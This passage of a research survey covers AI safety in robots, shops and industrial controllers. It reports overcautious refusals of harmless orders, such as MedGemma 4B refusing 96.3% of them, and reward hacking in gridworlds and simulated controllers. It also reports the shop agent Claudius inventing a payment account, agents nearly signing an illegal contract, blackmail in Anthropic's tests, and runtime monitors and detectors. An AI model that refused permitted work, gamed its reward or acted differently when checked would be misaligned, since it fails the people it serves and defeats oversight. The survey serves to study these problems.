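Reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refuse 96.3% of harmless orders. Some strong models were overcautious even without the reminder. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused a third of the harmless orders, and a robot that did the same on a hospital ward might leave patients without help.

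The Claude models obeyed 13.5% of harmful orders on average, the lowest rate of any model family. Yet in DESPITE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest share of safe plans among the five best planners. The two tests differ in many ways, but these results suggest that a model can be good at refusing harmful orders but poor at identifying what could go wrong.

These violation rates are less certain than DESPITE's scores. GPT-5.4 judged the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 of its judgements by hand. They also switched off reasoning wherever they could, which may have made some models look less safe than they would be in use.

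### Training a model at the moment of danger

Targeted training can improve hazard awareness. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that can interpret images, on simulated household tasks. In one task, a robot has to put a peach from the fridge onto a dirty plate. It should wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards.

Their method starts with an attempt that went wrong. The software rewinds the simulation to the step that caused the problem, and a second model explains the mistake. The robot's model retries that step with the explanation in its input. The researchers then remove the explanation and train the model to prefer the new action to the old one in the same situation.

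On 32 tasks that the model had not trained on, safe completions rose from one to nine. Training it just to imitate the safe actions produced seven safe completions. Comparing whole safe attempts with whole unsafe ones produced none, probably because two long attempts differ in many ways unrelated to safety.

The total number of completed tasks fell from 21 to 19. The researchers also used the same 32 tasks to choose which saved version of the model to report, so the result may look a little better than it should.

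Safe completions rose from 4.8% to 46.9% on another 138 tasks, in which the robot had to handle an unfamiliar type of object. This is encouraging, but many of those tasks may be altered versions of ones the model had trained on. In a different simulator, the model's accuracy in dealing with hazards rose from 27.4% to 43.8%. It improved most on hazards involving property damage and appliance misuse, and barely at all on tripping hazards, for which the method had produced no training examples.

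Researchers can undo an accident such as a spill in a simulator but not in a real factory, and a simulator includes only the accidents that someone has programmed into it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could stop a real robot's dangerous action before it happens and supply a safe one, but they haven't tested this.

### When more analysis makes farm advice worse

A farm adviser can do harm without controlling any machinery. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 an analysis of which factors were linked to rice yields in 28 Japanese fields. The model wrote advice for the farmer. It then revised the advice ten times, each time writing code for further analysis and reading the results. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored every version from 1 to 7 without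 knowing the order:

| Judges | First version | Best version | Tenth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (third revision) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (fourth revision) | 5.18 |

The early revisions made the advice more specific. The later ones made it longer and more abstract, and added reasoning about costs although the data contained no prices. The crop scientists rated the later versions higher for considering costs but lower overall.

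The language models found roughly the right place to stop, but they rated the last version above the first, while the scientists thought the last was much worse. Claude Sonnet 4, which was judging its own work, was the least accurate at identifying the best version. A company that let its AI farm adviser check its own work might never notice the decline.

Even the best version of the advice may be unreliable. It included advice to keep the water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods, but the farm's data didn't include water depth. It also called for daily maximum temperatures above 25 °C, which are hard for a farmer to control in a field. The scientists judged the written advice, and nobody tested it on a crop. The study also covers only one farm and one advising model, so the third revision shouldn't be treated as a general stopping point.

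### Shops run by language models

The best-known trials in a real business began with Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which put a language model in charge of a small shop with a fridge in the company's San Francisco office. The AI safety company Andon Labs helped run the trial. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

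In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money. Anthropic reports that the model told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist and sold metal cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one pointed out that almost all of its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

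The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A second agent, acting as Claudius's chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

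Claudius also remained easy to mislead. It and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the problems by making them act like a friend who wants to be nice. That would be a clear case of chatbot training carrying over badly to operations, but the company didn't compare models trained differently to test this.

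Andon Labs has since moved on to shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In San Francisco it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

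A café in Stockholm run by a Google Gemini agent called Mona had similar trouble. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers competently, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It sometimes bought too much bread and sometimes ordered it too late for the café to serve sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suggests in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that Mona no longer had access to earlier orders once they didn't fit into the text it could process at one time.

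*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. New cafés often struggle, and without a similar café under a human manager, it is hard to say how much of this is Mona's fault. The duplicate orders are stronger evidence against Mona, because they resemble the failure in the Beer Game to count beer already on its way. An ordinary stock system that lists every past and pending order would help with both problems.

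### Competence, awareness or motive?

One way to tell these failures apart is to point out what the model missed and see what it does next. The onion contract was a failure of awareness, since the agents cancelled it as soon as they learned of the law. The discounts are harder to classify, because Claudius had already heard the objection and agreed with it. It may have forgotten its decision, or it may have put pleasing the current customer ahead of the profit it was supposed to make.

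| What happened | Probable failure | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A shop agent invented a payment account | Competence | Account details that it can't change |
| A café agent bought supplies it didn't need | Competence, perhaps memory | A record of all stock and orders |
| A planner left a knife near a child | Hazard awareness | Training on the step that causes the danger |
| Two agents agreed to an illegal contract | Awareness of the law | A legal check before signing |
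| A shop agent restored discounts it had agreed to end | Memory or motive | A price floor in the software |
| A robot obeyed an order to push a patient out of bed | Motive | Training to refuse, and limits on the robot's movements |

The last row is a failure of motive because the order itself describes the harm. But it fits Christiano's narrow definition poorly, since a robot that obeys is trying to do what the person giving the order wants, even though the patient wants something else. The blackmail by models in Anthropic's tests was a clearer failure of motive, because no one had asked for it.

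Most of the shop failures, and all the dangerous plans in DESPITE, can be explained without assuming bad motives. They can still cause harm, and more training in honesty or obedience is unlikely to fix them.

### From a simulated room to a real site

None of these trials took place in an industrial plant. The closest evidence is from the slurry tank in Nanjing, where a language model's judgement barely improved the soft sensor's estimates and the model never controlled the tank. The official advice is not to use language models for safety decisions in industrial plants.

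As an industrial version of the knife example, suppose a supervisor tells a maintenance agent to restart a pump because the new seal has arrived. Switching the pump on would complete the task, but a safe plan would first check that nobody still has their hands inside it. DESPITE would list the technician's position among the facts, but in a plant the only sign that someone is working on the pump might be a paper tag on the switch, which the agent can't see.

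Zhang and colleagues argue that deployed systems will fail at least as often as the models in their tests, because a model that plans dangerously from a complete description won't plan more safely when it relies on a camera. This is plausible for the same model on the same tasks. But they chose the main tasks for their difficulty, and real robots often have separate safeguards, such as a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close. The 28% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a robot in a home or hospital would hurt someone. That rate could be far lower, or higher if the robot's surroundings are more confusing than the test.

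Simulated tests are better evidence of what a model can get wrong, and of which of two models is more likely to get it wrong. They are weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model makes no mistakes in n tries, its true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on the 1,044 difficult tasks would therefore leave room for an error rate of up to

3 ÷ 1,044 = 0.29%.

A robot that did 100 such tasks a day could still make about two dangerous plans a week, even if the test matched its work exactly.

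Trials in real shops uncover problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as the onion contract, but mistakes in a snack shop usually do little harm. A plant or hospital could let an agent write plans without carrying them out, as the hotel valve controller did, and have experienced staff mark the dangerous ones. Those plans would at least deal with the site's real equipment and incomplete records. But the staff could miss some hazards, and they would not see how the agent responds when its own action goes wrong.

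## Which alignment methods work on systems without language?

The hotel valve controller takes in 21 numbers and puts out a valve position, so it can't read a rule, refuse an order or explain a plan in words, as a language model can. Methods that depend on words are therefore of little use for it. Methods that deal with rewards and behaviour are more promising. Research on reward hacking carries over best, partly because much of it began with systems that don't use language.

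### The robot with a bucket on its head

In the tomato-watering gridworld, a simulated robot moves around a small grid and waters tomato plants by walking onto them. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The robot earns points for each plant that looks watered. One cell contains a bucket, and while the robot stands there with the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered, so it can earn the most points by staying in that cell. After 100 steps there, about 95% of the plants it had watered would be dry.

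In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each test world a second score that the agent never sees. In the watering task, this score counts the plants that really are watered. They call a task a specification problem if the two scores differ, and a robustness problem if the scores agree but something else, such as changed surroundings, makes the task hard. They trained two standard learning algorithms, which became good at earning the visible points but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers expected this, since a robot can't learn from the points that the bucket is a cheat and not a clever sprinkler.

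They chose these problems with very powerful future AI in mind, but even a simple irrigation controller could have one of them. If its reward depends on a moisture probe, it could learn to soak the soil around the probe and leave the rest of the bed dry. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents in the same gridworlds.

### Better controllers can do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used simulators of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose, plus an Atari game, instead of toy grids. They trained controllers on nine flawed proxy rewards and varied how capable the controllers were.

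In one traffic task, the controller drives a few of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The goal is short journeys with smooth driving, but the proxy uses average speed in place of journey time. Small networks let their car merge, which slows the others a little. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp and never merge. Suppose merging would slow 20 cars to 50 km/h. If two of them wait on the ramp forever and the other 18 drive at 60 km/h, the average speed is 54 km/h, so the proxy improves even though two cars never arrive.

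With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true goal. In four of those cases the decline was sudden, so tests on a slightly smaller network would have given little warning. Better sensing could also do harm, because it gives a controller more ways to pursue whatever its reward measures. When the epidemic controller got data from more widespread testing, its true score fell slightly while its proxy score stayed about the same.

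Nor were these absurd proxies. In most cases the proxy and the true goal had a clear positive correlation.

A theory of reward hacking can describe how a controller in the glucose task departs from a goal, but people have to choose whose goal it should serve. Pan and colleagues treat the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true goal, on behalf of a patient who can't afford much insulin. A larger network lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the patient would have saved money by accepting more emergency visits. Later researchers used the same simulator with the roles reversed, making cost the proxy and health the goal.

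### Defining a good proxy

Designers pick a proxy because it tracks the goal in the situations they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this into a definition. It uses a base policy, meaning an existing way of running the system, such as how drivers normally merge or how a farm normally fertilises. Each situation and action that occurs under the base policy is scored on both the proxy and the true goal, and the measure is a correlated proxy if the two sets of scores have a correlation r above zero.

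Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

This definition draws the boundary of reward hacking in a different place from the distinction between a mistaken target and a gamed measurement. In the wheat example, a program that maximises yield applies 200 kg of nitrogen and earns the farmer €1,560 a hectare. A farmer who used to apply 140 kg earned €1,542, so the program is an improvement and is not hacking its reward. A farmer who used to apply 176 kg loses €14.40 a hectare, so the same program counts as hacking its reward. The definition matches the farmer's practical decision about whether to switch the program on, although it sounds odd that the same program is hacking for one farmer and not for the other.

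### Why it helps to stay near normal practice

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true goal:

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old mix. Each combination of situation and action contributes its new share squared, divided by its old share, and χ² is the total minus 1, which is zero if the mix hasn't changed.

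Suppose a fertiliser controller learns from a satellite's greenness reading, which has a correlation of 0.8 with yield under the farm's usual practice. Fertilising late in the season makes up 1% of the farm's decisions. If we sort all decisions into "late" and "other", the numbers look like this:

| Share of late decisions under the new controller | χ² | Proxy improvement needed before the formula guarantees any benefit |
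|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | Any |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 5.82 | 1.45 |

The required proxy improvement depends on how unusual the new behaviour is, as well as how much of it there is. Raising the late share from 1% to 25% requires an improvement of 1.45 standard deviations. The same 24-point rise in something the farm already does half the time would require only 0.29. If the farm has never fertilised late, the formula gives no guarantee, because no records show what greenness indicates after late fertilising.

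The researchers therefore train a controller on

proxy score − λ × √χ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and should be larger when the correlation is weaker. Nobody can calculate χ² directly for a complicated system. A second network estimates it by learning to tell whether a situation came from the old policy or the new one. The easier they are to tell apart, the larger the penalty.

The formula gives a floor, which may be zero or negative. Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some cases no policy can raise the floor above zero, even though a better policy exists. Following the formula would then prevent hacking but might bring no improvement.

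### From chatbots to controllers and back

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model compares only the actions, which for a chatbot are its answers. That is enough when the model writes one answer and the episode ends, but the effects of a controller's actions add up. If a glucose controller gives slightly less insulin than the original every time, each decision looks almost normal while the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty above also compares the situations that the actions lead to.

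Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on four control tasks and a small chatbot. These are scores on the true goal, and higher (or less negative) is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual chatbot penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
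| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

With no penalty, every system ended up worse than its base policy. The usual chatbot penalty prevented the severe failures, but in the epidemic and glucose tasks the controller performed only about as well as its base policy. The χ² penalty did better, achieving around 85% of the improvement from training on the true goal in the glucose and traffic tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task.

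One definition and one formula cover both a chatbot and an insulin controller, which is the best evidence that an alignment idea can work on systems with and without language. However, the usual chatbot penalty didn't transfer well without a change that matters a great deal for a controller but makes no difference for a model answering a single question.

The method's main requirement is an acceptable base policy, which a gas plant or a farm could meet more easily than most because an operator with years of logs already has one. The researchers built theirs in a similar way, from a standard model of human driving, an existing insulin controller, and a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. The method doesn't suit a narrow predictor such as a sepsis score, which chooses no actions and so has no behaviour to keep near normal practice. The formula also compares two policies in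 the same surroundings, so its guarantee weakens if a sensor drifts after someone has estimated r.

### How strong should the penalty be?

The table above shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by checking the true goal. Operators who need a proxy can't make that check. Liu, Sun and Zheng make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). They train controllers against the worst true goal that would still fit the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true goal. Their controllers had better worst-case scores than the original method's and did about as well on the actual goals.

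They still had to assume a correlation, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Their search yielded 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They also found that the original method sometimes led controllers into situations that the base policy never visits, where the formula provides no guarantee. The network estimating the penalty had not trained long enough, and training it longer greatly reduced the problem.

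A more basic objection is that the best policy may look nothing like normal practice, so a penalty strong enough to stop hacking would also stop the improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether any penalty strength would rank an ideal policy above both a cautious reference policy and a hacking one, using four gridworlds with ten training runs each. Such a strength existed in 0% to 30% of runs in the tomato world, depending on the set-up, and in none of the runs in another world.

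The test compared only three policies, so an imperfect policy could still have beaten the cautious one. Roughly the same thing happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato experiment, where the base policy was good but made a random move 10% of the time. This suggests that the method suits gradual improvements to a process that already works reasonably well. It is poorly suited to discovering a completely new way to run a plant.

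Opryshko and colleagues propose checking what a controller learns from, instead of how much it changes. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the software trains two temporary copies of the controller, one with the experience and one without. It scores both by what the controller has already learned to value. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the software discards the experience.

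The method worked about as well as training on the true goal in the gridworlds and on three simulated robots, including a walking robot that received extra reward when hard impacts overloaded its motion sensor. But it needs some early data without any hacking in it, and it can't reject a mistake that is already part of the controller's learned values. In the tomato world it worked only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real state of the plants, and a greenhouse with a bad thermometer has no such model.

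### Asking people which result is better

Preference learning, the first half of RLHF, assumes that people can tell which of two results is better, but the results don't have to be text.

Embedded systems even have an advantage here, because an engineer has usually written down a reward that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use preferences to correct such a formula instead of learning one from nothing:

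repaired reward = engineer's reward + learned correction

The software compares runs of the newly trained controller with runs of an existing reference policy. Where the formula disagrees with the preferences, the correction mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour. The controller then trains on the repaired reward, and the process repeats. On the traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomato tasks, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, usually with fewer comparisons, and it always beat the reference policy. But in the glucose task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

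A program, rather than people, generated every preference in these experiments from the true goal, with some random error, because asking experts would have cost too much. The comparisons also covered very long runs. A glucose run contains 5,760 decisions, which is 20 days of treatment at one decision every five minutes. An epidemic run contains 192 decisions, or about six months if the controller makes one a day.

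The simulated rater could judge these runs because it had access to their outcomes. An agronomist comparing two fertiliser plans in June would have to guess how each would turn out. If agronomists pick the better plan 75% of the time, about 29 judgements would be enough to show that their preference for it isn't due to chance. If they pick it only 55% of the time, it would take about 780.

Adding raters can correct for random mistakes like these, but not for shared ones. If most agronomists expect the greener field to yield more, the reward model will learn to reward greenness, and the controller will fertilise late again. Raters could avoid guessing by waiting for the harvest, but by then the farm can weigh the grain and doesn't need their comparisons.

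Preferences are more useful where people feel the effect soon, as in an office, where someone knows within minutes whether it has become too warm. Ihianle (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, uses a model of people's comfort to train controllers that raise or lower the temperature. The controllers were tested only on predictions, never in a real room. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a controller that uses people's preferences as feedback while running and allows for the time the system takes to settle after a change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues, who corrected a reward in a similar way for robots handling objects.

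People could also compare outcomes instead of actions. A farmer can't tell which June plan is better, but can say whether preventing €20 of damage to water and air is worth losing €10 of profit per hectare. A crop model could then search for a plan with the preferred outcome. This uses people's judgement for the question of values. The plan would only be as good as the crop model, and there seem to be no trials of the full method on a working farm.

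Human preferences are less useful for training a narrow predictor. For a model that predicts sepsis, a record of whether the patient developed it is a better training label than an opinion about which risk score looks more sensible, even though the definition of sepsis is disputed.

### Rules for a system that can't read

Grading answers against written principles requires output whose meaning a reader can compare with a principle. The principle "Don't help anyone make a weapon" can apply to a set of instructions, but neither it nor any principle about kindness or honesty applies to an order for 380 bottles of shampoo. Whether that order is harmful depends on demand for shampoo and what else is in the warehouse.

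Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the valve controller receives no requests and must set the valve's position every five minutes. Leaving the valve where it is may be the wrong choice on a hot afternoon. The nearest equivalents to refusal are a predictor that passes unfamiliar cases to a person and a hard limit enforced outside the network.

Engineers can write a kind of principle for a controller if they translate it into its measurements. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses a formal language for statements about time. In one of the gridworlds from Leike and colleagues, a robot has to cross an island without falling into the water. Its reward comes from three rules:

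- Always stay out of the water: 100
- Eventually reach the goal: 50
- Every step: −1

A separate program monitors the robot and calculates the reward. The rules are exact, but they can only refer to things the program can measure. The hotel could use the rule "Never let the lobby go above 26 °C", but not "Don't make the guests miserable". If the thermometer has drifted, the lobby can go above 26 °C without the program detecting it.

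### Looking for storms inside a weather model

Interpretability tools operate on internal signals, which any neural network has, so language isn't a requirement in principle.

One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder. Single units in a network often respond to many unrelated things, so the autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, each a combination of units, and represents the network's state at any moment using only a few of them. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at when it is active.

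MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained autoencoders on the internal signals of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting network, across 40 years of weather. One autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 were active at any point on the globe. One of these features tracked tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. Other features tracked the spread of sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data about ice.

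Turning the cyclone feature up made forecast storms stronger, and turning it down made them weaker, in a physically consistent way. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network uses the feature. The researchers also examined an untrained copy of GraphCast, whose features had daily and seasonal cycles too. Those cycles must have come from the weather data, not from training.

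MacMillan and Ouellette also found that some features followed the grid of points on which GraphCast does its calculations, often with no connection to the weather. This could be a fault that makes forecasts slightly worse, or it could be a harmless result of the design. They left the question open.

Other researchers have extended the approach during 2026. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a general forecasting model, by its own account for the first time. It found only one earlier study of how this type of network works internally on time series, and that study examined a small classifier. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) again studies storms. The work has barely begun in hospitals. In November, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) found no earlier use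 of sparse autoencoders on clinical models that represent both time and space explicitly.

Sparse autoencoders need some adapting, because the standard versions ignore the structure of time series, such as patterns that several measurements share (*TSAE*, 2026). *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) reports that in weather models they can produce features that are never active or that mix several physical processes. Its modified version kept 95.2% of its features active. This is weak evidence that anyone could use it to find a fault, since an active feature can still be meaningless.

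Features are also harder to name in a system without language. A person can name a language model's feature by reading the words it responds to. MacMillan and Ouellette could recognise a cyclone feature because other people had already marked the cyclones on years of weather maps. An industrial plant would need similar records of the conditions that matter, but it would have the fewest examples of the rare faults that worry engineers most.

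So far, none of this work appears to have led an operator to find and repair a fault in a deployed system. Simpler tools have come closer. The heat maps showed that a leaf-disease network was attending to the background, which suggested field photographs as a remedy. An engineer could learn a lot about the hotel controller by changing one of its 21 inputs at a time and plotting the valve's position.

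### Checking behaviour without an explanation

Developers of language models can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This doesn't work for a network that controls valves, because it writes no reasoning. An engineer could have a language model describe what the network is doing, but the description would be the language model's guess about a different system.

For chatbots, scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't fully check) often involves a second model that criticises an answer in words. A controller gives no arguments to criticise, but software can compare its actions with those of a controller that people already trust. Pan and colleagues built several such detectors. They measured each one by its AUC, here the chance that it would find a randomly chosen bad controller more suspicious than a good one:

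| Task | Average difference in actions (Jensen–Shannon) | Average difference in actions (Hellinger) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, average speed as the proxy | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The names in brackets are two standard ways to measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but every detector scored below 60%, which is close to guessing, on at least one task. A plant wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose. The method might still help decide which controllers a person should examine first.

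Random inspection also remains useful. Leike and colleagues mention the diesel cars that behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test. Engineers had programmed those cars to cheat, but a learned controller could learn similar behavior if its inputs reveal when someone is checking. Random checks with a separate instrument are hard to prepare for. In the hotel, a technician could do them with a hand-held thermometer.

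For a controller, the equivalent of red-teaming is a simulated stress test, which looks for dangerous conditions instead of prompts. In one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, for example, an agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and is then tested with the bridge moved by one cell.

Unlike a chatbot's testers, a greenhouse company could simulate every combination of seven thermometer errors, nine outdoor temperatures and six heater strengths in 378 runs, and see which ones damage the crop. Ten values for each of the hotel controller's 21 inputs would give 10²¹ combinations, too many to simulate, so a search program would have to look for the worst ones. Both methods would miss any danger that the simulator leaves out, such as a technician who props the greenhouse door open.

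### Which methods fit

In this table, "untested" means that a search found no published test on that kind of system.

| Method | What it assumes | Narrow predictor | Learned controller | Best evidence outside language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving normal practice | An acceptable base policy, and a proxy that tracks the goal under it | No fit: it takes no actions | Good fit | Simulated traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomatoes; untested in a working plant |
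| Screening of surprising rewards | Early data without hacking | No fit | Good fit if the data exist | Gridworlds and simulated robots; untested in a working plant |
| Preference learning | People can tell which result is better | Little need: outcomes make better labels | Fits when effects appear soon | Simulated preferences; untested with experts judging season-long results |
| Written principles | Output that a reader can compare with a rule | No fit | Only as formal rules about measurements | Gridworlds |
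| Refusal training | Requests in words | No fit | No fit | None possible |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features that someone can recognise | Fits large networks | Possible; untested | Weather and forecasting models; no known repair |
| Reading written reasoning | The system writes its reasoning | No fit | No fit | None possible |
| Scalable oversight | A trusted controller or an independent check | Audits, once outcomes arrive | Partial fit | Simulated traffic and epidemic, with unreliable detectors |
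| Red-teaming as stress tests | A simulator or test set that includes the dangers | Good fit | Good fit | Field photographs for leaf models; gridworlds for controllers |

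## What does safety engineering already cover?

One reply to the charge that alignment researchers neglect farms, plants and hospitals is that engineers already work on safety there. Engineers were controlling dangerous machinery long before anyone trained a neural network to run it. Their main discipline is functional safety, which aims to keep the physical risk from failing or malfunctioning equipment acceptably low. Its methods don't depend on the controller's objective, so they apply equally to a valve network and a steam boiler.

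### Hazard analysis of a farm robot

Hazard analysis starts with the harm and works back to its causes. Engineers list the ways they can foresee a machine hurting someone and rate how severe and likely each is. They then change the design until every serious hazard is rare enough.

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that drives through strawberry tunnels at night and shines ultraviolet light on the plants to control mildew. The light damages human eyes. In the worst case that an earlier analysis identified, a worker approaches from the side as the robot moves between rows, and the robot detects the worker only within 3.6 metres, too late to stop the light. The analysts rated this case both critical and probable.

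To find out how much a better detector would help, the researchers modelled the person, the robot and the detector, giving each a few states and set probabilities of moving between them. In the model, the robot pauses if it detects someone more than 3 metres away, and anyone who gets closer while the robot is changing rows counts as injured. A program called a model checker then calculated the probability of an injury across every possible sequence of moves. A simulation would have sampled only some of the sequences and might have missed rare ones.

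| Detector | Detects a person beyond 7 m | Detects a person at 3 to 7 m | Risk of injury, compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0% | 0% | Same |
| Ordinary | 40% | 70% | About a tenth |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About a hundredth |

Making people more wary of the robot also lowered the risk, but not to an acceptable level. A manufacturer could use results like these to decide, before building anything, whether an expensive detector is worth buying.

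However, the detection rates are assumptions, and a camera that finds 99% of people in a test hall may do much worse in a wet tunnel at night, as the leaf-disease models did in the field. The model also assumes that each chance to detect someone is independent of the others. If a detector misses 1% of people at each of two distances, it misses someone both times in one approach out of 10,000 when the misses are unrelated, but possibly in one out of 100 when a dark raincoat causes both.

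### Independent safety functions

The robot's detector is a safety function, meaning equipment meant to prevent a particular accident. The cross-industry standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how much they reduce risk. Adam and colleagues estimate that the ordinary detector would reach level 1 and the high-performance one level 2. Their estimate covers only the numerical part of the standard, which also sets requirements for how engineers design, test and maintain the equipment.

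The table below gives the levels for a function that acts only when something goes wrong. Its last column applies the 3 ÷ n rule for tests without a failure.

| Level | Minimum risk reduction | Most failures allowed | Perfect tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 times | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 100 times | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
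| SIL 4 | 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

In a gas plant, the safety function might be a separate pressure gauge wired to a valve that shuts off the flow. Suppose the neural network controlling the plant lets the pressure get dangerously high once a year, and the shut-off fails once in 100 times. An accident then happens about once a century, and nobody has had to look inside the network, which is a big advantage over trying to train the network to be safe.

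The arithmetic works only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose 5% of the dangerous episodes begin with a fault in a gauge that the controller and the shut-off share, so that neither responds. The yearly risk becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or one accident every 17 years.

Separate equipment can fail too. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and an independent switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in position, but its supplier hadn't made this clear to the people who installed and ran it.

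### Handing control to something simpler

A shut-off valve stops the process, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. A runtime monitor is less disruptive. It checks the system as it runs and, if it detects a problem, hands control to a simple, verified controller while there is still time to recover. Engineers can verify the simple controller because it has only a few rules, however complicated the learned controller is.

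The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a learned controller manages a tank that overflows at 10 metres. The level can rise by at most 0.5 metres a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close. The monitor has to switch at

10 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 8.5 metres.

The plant therefore can't use the top 1.5 metres of the tank, even if the learned controller could have done so safely. With a slower valve or a less accurate gauge, the unused space would have to be larger. If the gauge drifts until it reads 2 metres low, the monitor won't switch until the true level reaches 10.5 metres, after the tank has overflowed.

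### Learned cooling with a way back

The best-documented example of this approach with a learned controller comes from commercial cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. The system controlled the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

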